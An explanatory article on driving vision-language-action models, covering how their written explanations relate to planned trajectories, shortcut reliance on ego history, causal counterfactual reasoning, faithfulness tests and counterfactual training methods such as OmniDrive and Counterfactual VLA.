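# Counterfactual reasoning as a test of language-model driving plans

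## Driving models that plan and explain

A driving vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and text and produces language and a driving plan for the next few seconds. The language is usually a short explanation of the plan, and developers present it as the reason for the car's behaviour.

Engineers first built self-driving software as a chain of modules that detected objects, predicted their motion and planned a path. End-to-end driving replaced this chain with jointly trained networks that map sensor data directly to the car's motion. These networks remain fragile in rare and dangerous situations, which have few training examples. From about 2023, researchers added language models, hoping that general knowledge and step-by-step reasoning would help. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 130 methods, traces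 the early attempts to GPT-style models that received the scene as a text prompt. By 2025, most developers were instead fine-tuning open vision-language models on driving data.

A car is approaching a pedestrian crossing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The model driving the car writes that it will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing, and it plans a path on which the car slows. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) open *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* with nearly this case. They call the model's sentence a double promise because it implies both that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian was a cause of the slowing. Counterfactual questions, which ask what the car would have done had something been different, can check both claims.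 Researchers can ask whether the car would have slowed with nobody at the crossing, or if the model's text had read "the crossing is clear". How informative the answers are depends on how the model is built and how researchers score its plans.

### What goes in and what comes out

The models take much the same inputs. *Geo-VLA* (2026) lists a front camera image, the ego history (the recent speed and motion of the "ego" car, the one the model drives), the car's current state of motion and a navigation command. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that uses several cameras, two seconds of history and optional text such as a route instruction. Only the camera images show the pedestrian.

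These models produce up to three kinds of output. One is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before or beside its plan. In Alpamayo-R1, the trace is a single sentence that links a driving decision to its causes. To make the training examples, NVIDIA's annotators chose from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering. Slowing for a pedestrian counts as "yield", which is a separate decision from stopping at a red light. Other models write longer structured reasoning or answer a series of questions about the scene.

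A meta-action is a driving decision in words, such as stop, slow down or keep speed. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, use exactly those three, because a discrete decision is easier to interpret than a continuous path. (NVIDIA gives the term a finer meaning. Its meta-actions are momentary changes such as "gentle decelerate", which software labels ten times a second, so one decision to yield becomes a string of them.)

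The trajectory is a list of the car's planned positions at fixed time steps. Alpamayo-R1 produces 64 of them, a tenth of a second apart, each with two coordinates and a heading. The network predicts an acceleration and a curvature for each step, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts these into a path. It does not predict positions directly because noise in the recorded positions tended to disrupt training. With an acceleration of −2 m/s² at every step, the car at the crossing loses 0.2 m/s per step and slows from 10 to 8 m/s in the first second.

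The same meta-action can fit very different paths. "Slow down" fits both a path that ends before the crossing and one that continues across it at a reduced speed.

### How the text is connected to the path

In the most direct arrangement, the model writes the path as a continuation of the text. A language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. AutoVLA, one of the models that Manalu and colleagues tested, adds tokens that represent small pieces of vehicle motion. It writes its reasoning before the motion tokens, so editing the reasoning changes the context from which it generates the path.

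Alpamayo-R1 generates paths with a separate, smaller network. As the language model processes the images, the car's past motion and its own reasoning sentence, it stores intermediate results for every token, which the path generator then reads. Using a technique called flow matching, the generator starts with random values for the accelerations and curvatures and refines them in ten steps into a drivable path. This is much faster than writing out a path as 128 tokens, two for each of the 64 points. The path generator's training errors are not used to update the language model, so the networks that produce the sentence and the path are trained partly separately. ORION, another model in the study by Manalu and colleagues, also has a separate planner, but it receives a summary vector from the language model instead of the emitted text, so the wording can affect the path only to the extent that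 the vector reflects it.

In other models, the planning head, the part that outputs the path, does not take the text as input. Manalu and colleagues say they excluded a model called OmniDrive from their tests for this reason. Tang and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a model produces text and path in parallel from the same visual features, and the text may explain the action after the fact. They also describe a related case in which developers train a model on written reasoning, then shorten or drop the writing when the car drives, to save time.

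An explanation can affect the plan only if the planning head takes the text as input. If it doesn't, the architecture alone shows that editing the text cannot change the plan, and no experiment is needed. The explanation might still be accurate, since both outputs are computed from the same features.

In the other arrangements, the text can affect the path but is not guaranteed to. The path generator also receives the images and the ego history, and imitation training rewards a path close to the one a human drove, whether or not the network used the text to produce it. If the ego history predicts that path well enough, training does little to make the network use the text.

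### Scoring a plan

The usual score is displacement error, the average distance in metres between two trajectories, normally the planned one and a reference. For planned positions $w_1, \dots, w_H$ and reference positions $r_1, \dots, r_H$ it is

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \lVert w_i - r_i \rVert .$$

Papers often report the distance between the two final points as well.

Suppose the crossing begins 26 metres ahead of the car, and the human driver in the recording braked at 2 m/s², stopping after 25 metres. The table gives the distance the car covers with that driver and under three possible plans: holding the speed, braking at 1 m/s², and braking at 3 m/s².

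| Time | Recorded driver | Keeps speed | Brakes gently | Brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9 m | 10 m | 9.5 m | 8.5 m |
| 2 s | 16 m | 20 m | 18 m | 14 m |
| 3 s | 21 m | 30 m | 25.5 m | 16.5 m |
| Displacement error | – | 4.67 m | 2.33 m | 2.33 m |

Gentle braking and hard braking get the same displacement error, although gentle braking takes the car onto the crossing just after the three-second mark at about 7 m/s and hard braking stops it more than nine metres short. Displacement error measures resemblance to one recorded drive, so it penalises a safe alternative as readily as a dangerous one. Manalu and colleagues also use the same formula to compare two plans from one model, before and after an intervention (a deliberate change to one thing with the rest held fixed). The result measures how far the plan moved, not whether it improved.

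Open-loop testing scores a plan against a recording, and the car never acts on the plan. This method uses real sensor data and real traffic, which avoids simulator errors. In closed-loop testing, the model drives the car, usually in simulation. Each plan moves the car, and the model plans again using images from the new position.

Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree in either direction. A plan that brakes too gently at one instant might be followed half a second later by one that brakes harder, and Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* that an open-loop failure could in principle vanish once the model can react as it approaches. Conversely, small errors can build on one another until the car is in a situation that no recording covers. A weakness of closed-loop tests is that they depend on simulated images and simulated behaviour of other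 road users. Some tests are only partly closed-loop, because they replay the recorded movements of other road users whatever the car does.

### Shortcuts, causal confusion and the ego history

A shortcut is a regularity in the training data that lets a model score well without using the real cause. At the crossing, the human driver may have lifted off the accelerator before the model has to produce a plan. The ego history then shows a falling speed, so the plan "continue to slow" matches the recording even if the model ignores the pedestrian.

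This is also a case of causal confusion, in which a model that learns by imitation treats something that accompanies an action, or results from it, as the action's cause. The falling speed was an effect of the driver's response to the pedestrian. A model that slows because the car is already slowing has no reason to start braking when nobody has started for it. Oh and Lee list both failings as established problems of end-to-end driving. (The term has a narrower sense in *Alpamayo-R1*, where it refers to training explanations that cite events from after the moment of decision. NVIDIA's annotators had to pick out causes from the two seconds before that moment.)

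The best-known demonstration predates most driving VLAs. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives. They gave it no camera input, only the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a driving command. Its displacement errors at one, two and three seconds were 0.15, 0.32 and 0.59 metres, an average of 0.35. Two leading camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, averaged 0.37 and 0.46 when their planning modules also received the car's motion data, and 1.25 and 1.03 when they did not. A rule that continued straight at the current speed averaged 0.83, a lower error than either planner had without motion data.

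Much of this is due to the recordings, because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving. But Li and colleagues also intervened on a finished model, VAD. When they fed it blank images, its perception module failed completely but its plans hardly got worse, while changing the speed input altered the plans a great deal. The camera-free network's paths hit the edge of the road more often than UniAD's (2.9% against 1.6%), a weakness that the standard scores did not show.

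Some reliance on the car's own motion is sensible, because a car's current speed largely determines where it will be in one second. Improvement from motion data is therefore weak evidence on its own that a planner ignores the images. *OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that average errors for two planners containing language models fell from 1.98 to 0.33 metres and from 2.34 to 0.40 metres once the planners received the car's motion. These figures show how much the score depends on motion data, but not whether the planners used the images.

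In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 50,000 samples of real-world driving from the nuPlan benchmark, withholding different inputs from different versions. A version that had no images and wrote no reasoning scored 92.92 on nuPlan's open-loop measure at three seconds, while the version with images and a reasoning trace scored 92.56. Without the car's motion history, current state and navigation information, the score fell to 54.56 and the displacement error rose from 0.33 to 2.26 metres.

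The closed-loop scores were also nearly equal, at 92.54 without images and 92.38 with them, though the other road users in these tests did not react to the car. Closed-loop testing alone evidently does not expose the shortcut.

A version that never received images shows that the score does not require them, but showing that a model with images ignores them requires a test on a single finished model, like the blank images fed to VAD. Cercola and colleagues ran such tests on Alpamayo-1.5, a 2026 successor to Alpamayo-R1, and found that ego history dominates its speed planning too. They also explain that recordings are poor at revealing the problem because human drivers typically avoid situations where a moving car must brake for a stationary object in its path, so these are rare in the data.

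### Three questions about one car

In the crossing example, the model generated text saying the car would slow for the pedestrian, and the car slowed. Three questions remain, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

A driving model can be tested on whether it represents what matters in a scene, for example whether it contains information about a pedestrian and marks the pedestrian, rather than the van parked opposite, as the thing to slow for. Question-and-answer benchmarks test something like this, but they rarely check how the model would then drive the car.

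A driving model's explanation can describe its plan in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the text and the path agree, as when the sentence says "slow down" and the path slows. In the stronger sense, which researchers call faithfulness, the explanation must also reflect what produced the plan. If the model plans to slow only because the car was already slowing, the explanation "slow down" meets the weaker standard but not the stronger one. Displacement error is the same whether or not the explanation is faithful, because the path is identical in both cases.

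A model that notices a pedestrian and explains its plan truthfully may still drive unsafely. It could say that it is slowing for the pedestrian but brake at only 1 m/s², too gently to stop before the crossing. Another model could write a nonsensical explanation and still stop nine metres short. Closed-loop tests come closest to measuring safety, but Tang and colleagues observe that these tests rarely examine whether the reasoning was faithful.

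Tang and colleagues draw a similar three-way distinction between reasoning that describes the scene correctly, an action that relies on that reasoning, and safety in closed-loop driving. Relying on the reasoning can make the driving less safe. If the text wrongly reads "the crossing is clear" and the planner follows it, the explanation is faithful but the car does not slow down.

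## What a correct counterfactual answer can show

Suppose a researcher asks the model whether the car would have slowed at the crossing if nobody had been there, and the model correctly answers "no". The answer may be right because the model can work out what follows from an empty crossing, or because empty crossings and steady speeds go together in the training data. Even a thousand correct answers cannot distinguish between these explanations if all the questions resemble the training data. Causal theory makes it clearer what such questions mean and which further tests would help.

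### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) matches these to seeing, doing and imagining. What sounds like one question can have very different answers at different levels.

An invented log covers 100 drives past the crossing. Fifty take place in busy periods, when traffic always queues just beyond the crossing, and a pedestrian crosses in 40 of them. The other 50 take place in quiet periods, when there is no queue, and a pedestrian crosses in 10 of them. The car slows whenever there is a pedestrian or a queue. The log records whether a pedestrian crossed and whether the car slowed, but not whether there was a queue.

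| Level | Question | Notation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | When nobody was crossing, how often did the car slow? | $P(\text{slow} \mid \text{nobody})$ | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Intervention | If someone kept the crossing empty, how often would the car slow? | $P(\text{slow} \mid do(\text{nobody}))$ | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Counterfactual | When a pedestrian was crossing and the car slowed, how often would it have slowed with nobody there? | $P(\text{slow}_{\text{nobody}} \mid \text{pedestrian}, \text{slow})$ | 40 of 50 (80%) |

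The *do* marks a value that somebody sets rather than observes. Seeing an empty crossing is evidence of a quiet period, when there is no queue to slow for, but keeping people off the crossing has no effect on the queue. The counterfactual question covers only the drives that had a pedestrian. Most of those were in busy periods, so the car would usually have slowed anyway.

A counterfactual describes an individual case, while an intervention describes the average over a population. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), averaging the counterfactual results for all individuals must give the interventional result. For example, if the car would slow at an empty crossing in 40 of the drives that had a pedestrian and 10 of those that had none, then emptying the crossing in all 100 drives must result in the car slowing in 50.

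Someone who had only the log could calculate the 20% but not the other two figures. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. Recorded drives are data from the level of association, so a planner that brakes for pedestrians and one that relies on the ego history shortcut can fit them equally well.

The theorem concerns data without further assumptions, though. Bareinboim and colleagues also show that partial knowledge of what causes what can make it possible to calculate some of the higher-level answers. Language models also train on much text that explicitly describes causes, so the theorem does not rule out that a driving VLA has learned them.

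### Inferring what the question leaves out

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, defines a counterfactual by a three-step procedure: abduction, action and prediction. The steps for one drive in the invented log are as follows.

1. Abduction infers the hidden circumstances from what happened. There was a pedestrian and the car slowed. Of the 50 drives like this, 40 had a queue, so the probability of a queue is 80%.
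2. Action makes the change. The pedestrian disappears, and the queue, if there was one, stays.
3. Prediction works out the result. The car slows if there is a queue, so the probability that it would have slowed anyway is 80%.

If the car stayed slow well after the pedestrian had reached the far kerb, a queue is a much more likely cause. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of causal questions about recorded street scenes, includes a similar case. Whether a car would have behaved differently had the light been green depends on whether a vehicle ahead was also holding it back. A model that has only learned "green means go" will get this wrong.

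The levels also differ in which steps they use. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the procedure answers an interventional question if it skips abduction, and an associational one if it skips the action.

Two people can follow the steps correctly and still disagree, because the answer depends heavily on what they assume about the hidden circumstances. If pedestrians were equally common in busy and quiet periods, the answer for the same drive would be 50% instead of 80%. They might also disagree about what to hold fixed. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the standard reading, in which the actual and imagined worlds share their background conditions, and then develops an alternative. Someone who reasons backwards ("had the crossing been empty, it would probably have been a quiet period, so no queue either") changes the background and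 gets a lower figure. Ordinary English allows both readings, so a test question needs to specify which one applies.

Many tests described as counterfactual never require abduction. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much abduction adds to the difficulty, using short computer programs that each took a visible input and a hidden number. A language model saw the output for one input and had to work out what the output would have been for another, with the hidden number unchanged. In a comparison version, the model also saw the hidden number, so it only had to run the program again. Accuracy was 25–40% lower when models had to infer the number, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and the failures were mostly at the abduction step. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap, but a test that supplies all the relevant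 circumstances is still easier than one that requires abduction.

### Does it matter that most driving questions look forward?

Most "counterfactual" questions in driving research are about what would happen if the car acted differently now. OmniDrive's training questions, for example, are about simulated alternative paths, and Chembu and colleagues classify them as forward simulation. The model Counterfactual VLA revises its draft meta-actions before it produces a path. At the crossing, the equivalent question is "what will happen if the car keeps its speed?"

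A retrospective question starts from what happened. Suppose the car slowed, and the recording shows the pedestrian stepping back onto the kerb after two seconds. Would the car have hit them if it had kept going at 10 m/s? It would have reached the crossing, 26 metres away, after 2.6 seconds, so the answer is no, provided the pedestrian did not step back because the car was slowing. An answer to the forward question can't rely on such evidence and must allow for everything the pedestrian might do next.

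Oh and Lee object to calling both interventional and retrospective questions counterfactual. They argue that earlier driving work dealt only with interventions, so the effects of retrospective reasoning remain unexplored and it is unclear whether the reported gains came from causal reasoning at all. Their study uses accident videos, where one can ask whether the accident would have happened without its cause. Chembu and colleagues also consider the distinction important, because they think rare and dangerous situations call for reasoning that starts from an observed outcome.

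One could reasonably reply that a planner chooses between future actions whose outcomes do not exist yet, so it needs to answer the forward question. Grammar is also a poor guide to the difference between forward and counterfactual questions. Cumming and Winans (2021) argue in *Counterfactuals and Abduction* that "what would happen if" and "what will happen if" sentences differ less than philosophers have supposed, because "would" and "will" have much the same effect. The distinction is slight even in CausalDriveBench. When something is still affecting the car, such as a vehicle it is following, Chembu and colleagues describe their own counterfactual question as interventional at the present moment.

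The objection therefore has limited force for choosing a plan but more for explaining one. "The car slowed because of the pedestrian" is a claim about a single past event, and skill at predicting the results of possible actions is only indirect evidence that a model can assess such claims.

Researchers can rerun a finished model to test it. The recorded images and ego history contain all the planner's inputs, including the queue, so the researchers have little left to infer. They can remove the pedestrian, rerun the planner to see what this model would have done in this scene, and compare the result with the model's verbal answer. Agreement between the two is called counterfactual consistency.

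Testers have to decide when the pedestrian disappears. If the car had already begun to slow for the pedestrian, editing only the latest image leaves the falling speed in the ego history, and the model may plan to keep slowing because of it. Chembu and colleagues ask separately whether the car's state would change if an object had been absent for the whole two-second observation window, and whether it would change if the object had been absent only at the last instant. A fair test of absence over the whole window has to change the ego history as well as the images.

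### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to someone looking at the scene, whether or not it is faithful. "Slowing for the pedestrian" is plausible for any car that slows near a pedestrian, including one that is slowing for a queue. A reader therefore cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, add that reasoning can be functional (it improves the driving) without being faithful. To illustrate faithfulness, they describe a model that changes lane and cites a fallen tree blocking its lane as the reason. If the tree determined the manoeuvre, the car should go straight on once the tree is gone.

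They then define faithfulness formally, treating the model's output as a chain:

$$o \rightarrow z_1 \rightarrow z_2 \rightarrow z_3 \rightarrow a$$

Here $o$ is the observation (camera images and the car's own state), $z_1$ is a description of the scene, $z_2$ is a justification for the move, $z_3$ is a meta-action for speed and steering, and $a$ is the trajectory. At the crossing, $z_1$ might be "a pedestrian is entering the crossing", $z_2$ "the car must give way", and $z_3$ "yield and keep lane". In a typical model, each part can depend on everything before it, so the trajectory has the distribution $p(a \mid z_1, z_2, z_3, o)$. In an ideally faithful model, each part depends only on the part just before it, so the distribution is $p(a \mid z_3)$.

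The definition itself is about interventions. For any of the three steps of reasoning, $z_k$, and any replacement text $z'$,

$$p\big(a \mid o, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}, do(z_k = z')\big) = \sum_{z_3} p(z_3 \mid z')\, p(a \mid z_3).$$

The left side is what the car plans after someone overwrites step $k$. The right side is what it would plan if the only influences were the new text and whatever the model writes because of it. Foutter and colleagues call this requirement mechanistic faithfulness. In their example, "lane keeping" is replaced with "turn right". The trajectory must then turn right, and the images must not be able to restore the original plan.

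Taken literally, this standard is very demanding, because it lets the images affect the path only through the meta-action, and "yield" does not specify the distance to the crossing. Alpamayo-R1's path generator uses the images as well as the text, and without the images it would be hard to stop in the right place. A more practical requirement would let the path generator use the images to determine where and how hard the car brakes, but not to override the decision to brake.

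### Consistent text is not enough

Controlled edits of this kind are difficult to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues check ordinary outputs for consistency instead. They compare five pairs: the scene with its description, the description with the justification, the justification with the meta-action, the meta-action with the trajectory, and the justification directly with the trajectory. Each pair scores 1 if its parts are consistent and 0 if not. The trace's score is the product of the five, so a single inconsistent pair makes it 0.

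Their proposition is that a mechanistically faithful model always scores 1 if the judge of consistency makes no mistakes. If each part of a trace comes from the part before it, its content must be traceable to that part. A trace that fails the check therefore counts against faithfulness.

The proof counts less when the failure is in the first link, from scene to description, because it assumes that each step follows sensibly from the last. The planner that acts on the mistaken text "the crossing is clear" has a fault in perception. Its path does depend on the text, but the trace scores 0 because the description doesn't match the scene.

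The converse of the proposition is false, because a trace can be consistent without being faithful. For example, a model's planning head might not take the text as input. If there is a pedestrian, the text reads "pedestrian, give way, yield", and the car slows, then all five pairs are consistent and the trace scores 1. But replacing "yield" with "keep speed" would not change the path. Foutter and colleagues accept that consistency can filter out unfaithful traces but cannot certify the computation behind the ones that pass.

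Collecting more consistent traces from similar scenes would do little to show that the traces are faithful, because faithfulness is a claim about interventions and can't be tested just by observing outputs. This is another case of the gap between the observational and interventional levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy.

If the fallen tree is removed and the car then goes straight, its plan depended on the tree. This still does not show that the plan depended on the text, because the tree may have affected each separately. Testing whether the text affected the plan requires changing the text while keeping the scene the same.

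### Two models with similar scores

Agreement between answers and plans can be high for uninteresting reasons. In an invented example, researchers take 100 scenes in which the car would normally drive on and choose one change for each. Fifty of the changes are relevant, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing, and the rest are irrelevant, such as a different colour for the van parked opposite. The researchers ask the model whether the change would make the car stop, then make the change and look at the plan.

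| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "stop" after relevant changes | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Plan stops after relevant changes | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Answers "stop" after irrelevant changes | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Plan stops after irrelevant changes | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Answer and plan agree | 85% | 90% |
| Stopping rate, relevant minus irrelevant | 10 points | 80 points |

Model A always answers "stop" and nearly always stops, so it scores 85% on consistency even though its answers carry no information about its plans. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the overall rates of "stop" would produce by chance, is 0 for Model A and 0.8 for Model B. With only 50 changes of each kind, Model A's 10-point difference could easily be due to chance. If the researchers had tried only relevant changes, both models would have scored 90%.

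A good test needs irrelevant changes that alter the image about as much as the relevant ones do. Oh and Lee ran a test like this on accident videos, masking the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked. One model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned without counterfactual reasoning, changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the cause was masked, 45.7% when an irrelevant object was masked and 45.8% when only background was masked.

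Paraphrases provide a similar test for text. Replacing "the crossing is clear" with "nobody is on the crossing" should change neither the answer nor the plan. If a paraphrase changes the plan as much as a change of meaning does, the plan depends on the wording.

Repeat runs are necessary because many of these models sample randomly and can produce different plans from the same input. If Model B also stopped in one of every ten reruns of the unchanged scenes, randomness would be enough to explain its five stops after irrelevant changes. Researchers can fix the random numbers to see what the change did to one particular run, or average over many runs to get the typical effect. The introductory essay *What is a counterfactual?* explains the difference with a dice game, in which what would have happened if a player had chosen another number depends on whether the die would have landed the same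 way.

The counterfactual changes should also produce scenes unlike those in training, because a test that uses only familiar cases can miss a failure to generalise. When Vashishtha and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on a stronger model's worked solutions, accuracy rose by about 40% on programs of the same type but fell on programs with an unfamiliar structure. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers did improve accuracy on new kinds of code, to 1.5 to 2 times that of the original models.

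If Model B passes all of these tests, one could argue that it has causal understanding, because the term means systematic success on new changes, whether the model simulates the scene or draws on a huge stock of patterns. People credit each other with causal understanding on much the same evidence. This view also has some theoretical support. Under certain assumptions, an agent that keeps choosing well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

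This seems largely right as an account of understanding the scene, though it leaves open how wide the range of changes has to be. It also doesn't settle whether the explanation is faithful, because Model B's text and path could both respond correctly to every pedestrian without either affecting the other. That would be a problem for an engineer who hopes to fix a bad plan by correcting the sentence that comes with it, though one who only wants safe plans could accept it.

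## How counterfactual questions are used in training

A recording of the crossing contains only one drive, in which the human driver braked and stopped. Imitation training rewards a model for reproducing that path. But the recording does not show whether the car would have hit the pedestrian if it had kept its speed, or whether slightly gentler braking would also have been fine. In counterfactual training, developers try to fill this gap by inventing other plans for the recorded scene, working out where each would have led, and training the model to describe the outcomes as well as to drive.

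Wang and colleagues, who built the OmniDrive dataset, describe the benefit of counterfactual questions as denser supervision, and the case for it is good. A model can reproduce one braking manoeuvre by continuing the slowdown in its ego history. It can't use that shortcut to work out that keeping the speed ends in a collision, moving left ends in the oncoming lane and braking is safe, because the ego history is the same for all three. Human drivers also rarely run red lights or leave the road, so recordings contain few of the mistakes a planner most needs to avoid, but developers can invent as many examples as they like.

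A model might learn to answer the counterfactual questions without using that knowledge to plan, which would weaken the argument.

### OmniDrive: paths the driver did not take

Wang and colleagues started from nuScenes, whose recordings include the 3D positions of other road users and a map of the lanes. They produced alternative paths in two ways. The first starts with a choice to keep the lane, change left or change right. A program then lists the routes that connected lane centre lines allow and gives each one a speed profile in which the car accelerates, slows down or keeps a constant speed. Paths built this way seldom leave the road, so the team also grouped all of the car's recorded paths by shape and took typical ones from the groups. These can leave the road when used in a different place, because a gentle left bend that was fine on one street may run over the kerb on another.

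The program lays each path over the recorded scene and checks whether the car would hit anything, run a red light or leave the drivable area. A car that holds 10 m/s reaches the crossing after 2.6 seconds. If the pedestrian is in its way at that moment in the recording, the outcome is a collision.

GPT-4 then turns the results into questions and answers. Its input is all text: a description of the scene that GPT-4V wrote from the camera images, a list of the lanes and the objects on them, the invented path with its faults, and the human driver's path. One question is what could happen if the car accelerated and turned left, and the answer is a possible collision with oncoming traffic. Another type of question is what the car should do next and why. The answer is the path the human drove, with GPT-4's explanation of why it is safe.

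The other road users replay their recorded movements whatever path is invented for the car, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A pedestrian who walked calmly in front of a braking car might have jumped back from one that kept coming, so the label "collision" strictly means that the invented path overlaps with where the pedestrian went when the car braked. *BranchDrive* (2026) makes the related objection that datasets of this type express alternatives mainly in words or synthetic labels and generally lack the actual outcome of each action. Its own data come from a simulator that runs every candidate action from the same starting situation.

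Wang and colleagues built two models to find out which matters more, aligning images with language (Omni-L) or perceiving the scene in 3D (Omni-Q). Omni-Q compresses the views from all the cameras into a fixed set of vectors. Some of these are used to locate objects and lanes in 3D. Another 256 exchange information with them and then go to the language model, which therefore receives a summary already shaped by 3D perception.

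The reported results are significant improvements on DriveLM, a benchmark of questions about driving, and in open-loop planning on nuScenes. Early ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) give more detail on the 3D design, but none removed the counterfactual questions, so they cannot show what those questions contributed.

The results show only a loose connection between good answers and good plans. The full model's answers about the outcomes of invented paths had an average precision of 52.3%. For collisions, precision was 32.3%, so about two in three of its collision warnings were false alarms. Wang and colleagues saw some correlation between these scores and planning quality across the ablations. However, removing the training on lane positions barely changed the precision of the answers (51.2%) but nearly doubled the share of planned paths that crossed the road edge, from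 4.59% to 8.71%. Removing a set of extra questions about where objects were lowered precision to 45.8% and raised planned collisions from 3.79% to 4.93%, but fewer paths crossed the road edge (4.02%).

Some of the largest gains came from a simple navigation command rather than from reasoning. The command, which earlier work had derived from the recorded path, cut the displacement error from 1.98 to 0.84 metres and collisions from 3.79% to 0.94%. Oh and Lee later trained models on OmniDrive's data with and without counterfactual reasoning, and the model trained with it made fewer sideways manoeuvres.

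### Counterfactual VLA: checking a draft

OmniDrive's questions are about plans generated by a program. In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead ask a model a counterfactual question about its own plan. *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (2026) groups this model with other planners that learn from their mistakes, such as ELF-VLA, which is trained on a teacher model's diagnoses of failures and on corrected trajectories.

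Counterfactual VLA gives a three-billion-parameter language model input from two front cameras and 1.6 seconds of the car's motion history. The model first drafts a timetable of meta-actions for speed, steering and lane over the next 6.4 seconds. At the crossing, the draft might be to keep speed and keep the lane throughout. If the next word the model writes is "Action", it produces the path directly from the draft. If the word is "Thinking", it first explains in a short paragraph what is wrong with the draft and writes a corrected timetable, then produces the path. For the crossing, the paragraph would mention the pedestrian, and the corrected timetable would replace "keep speed" with "decelerate" and then "wait".

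To teach this, the developers needed examples of bad drafts with good corrections. They got these examples in three steps, which they call rollout, filter and label.

1. In the rollout, an earlier version of the model, which writes meta-actions but no checks, plans for every training scene twice. It produces six paths from its own meta-actions and six more from the correct ones, which software extracts from the human driver's recorded motion.
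2. The filter compares the two sets by their best path. For a set of paths $X$ and the human driver's path $r$, the measure is
$$\text{minADE}(X, r) = \min_{x \in X} \text{ADE}(x, r),$$
the displacement error of whichever path comes closest. A scene passes if the correct meta-actions give a lower error than the model's own, and the model's own give an error above 0.5.
3. For labelling, a much larger vision-language model, with 72 billion parameters, looks at the scene, the faulty draft and the human driver's meta-actions. It writes up to 80 words on why the draft is worse.

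Suppose all six of the model's own paths maintain speed at the crossing, with an error of 4.67 metres. When the path generator is given the instruction "decelerate", the best of its six paths slows gently, with an error of 2.33 metres. The scene passes because the path generator could do better with the right instruction, so the mistake was in the meta-actions.

The developers then mix around 200,000 such examples with ordinary driving data. They leave the faulty draft out of the training loss, so the model learns to correct it without learning to write it.

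There is some reason to doubt the labelling step. According to the supplement to *Counterfactual VLA*, the teacher model is shown the human driver's action and must justify it from visible cues without revealing that it has seen the action. Because the model works backwards from a known answer, the reason it gives only has to be plausible.

In one of the supplement's success stories, a pedestrian is finishing a crossing, with a queue of cars waiting beyond. The draft plan is to accelerate and then hold speed. The model's check cites the pedestrian and a yield sign as reasons to decelerate between 1.8 and 2.3 seconds, and the corrected plan decelerates between 2.3 and 2.8 seconds. The human driver did slow down at around that point, but to join the queue, after the pedestrian had cleared the crossing. The correction was good, but the stated reason was probably not the human driver's.

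### Where the 17.6% comes from

Peng and colleagues report up to 17.6% better trajectory accuracy and 20.5% better safety for Counterfactual VLA than for a model that outputs only a trajectory, with no meta-actions or text. The error of the best of six paths is 0.765 metres for Counterfactual VLA and 0.928 metres for the trajectory-only model. The share of planned paths that collide with another road user within five seconds is 1.94%, compared with 2.44% for the trajectory-only model.

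NVIDIA's own data cover 80,000 hours of human driving from 25 countries. The developers held back about 39,000 short clips for testing, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test on the same data. The test is also open-loop, so a collision means only that the planned path overlaps with the path of another road user.

Compared with a model that already writes meta-actions, Counterfactual VLA has smaller gains, improving accuracy by about 9% and reducing collisions by 14.7%. In an ablation, the developers trained the meta-action model on the same filtered scenes without the written checks. They also ran the finished Counterfactual VLA with checking turned off and with a check forced on every scene.

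| Version | Error, best of six paths | Error, average of six paths |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-actions only | 0.841 m | 1.622 m |
| Same, plus filtered scenes without written checks | 0.791 m | 1.504 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, checks switched off | 0.790 m | 1.489 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, checks optional | 0.765 m | 1.561 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, checks forced | 0.932 m | 2.114 m |

Of the total improvement of 0.163 metres over the trajectory-only model, 0.087 came with the meta-actions and another 0.050 with extra training on difficult scenes. That leaves 0.026 metres, about a sixth, for the counterfactual text. (Giving the meta-action model a route to follow, 20 points along the next 80 metres, reduced its error by 0.115 metres.)

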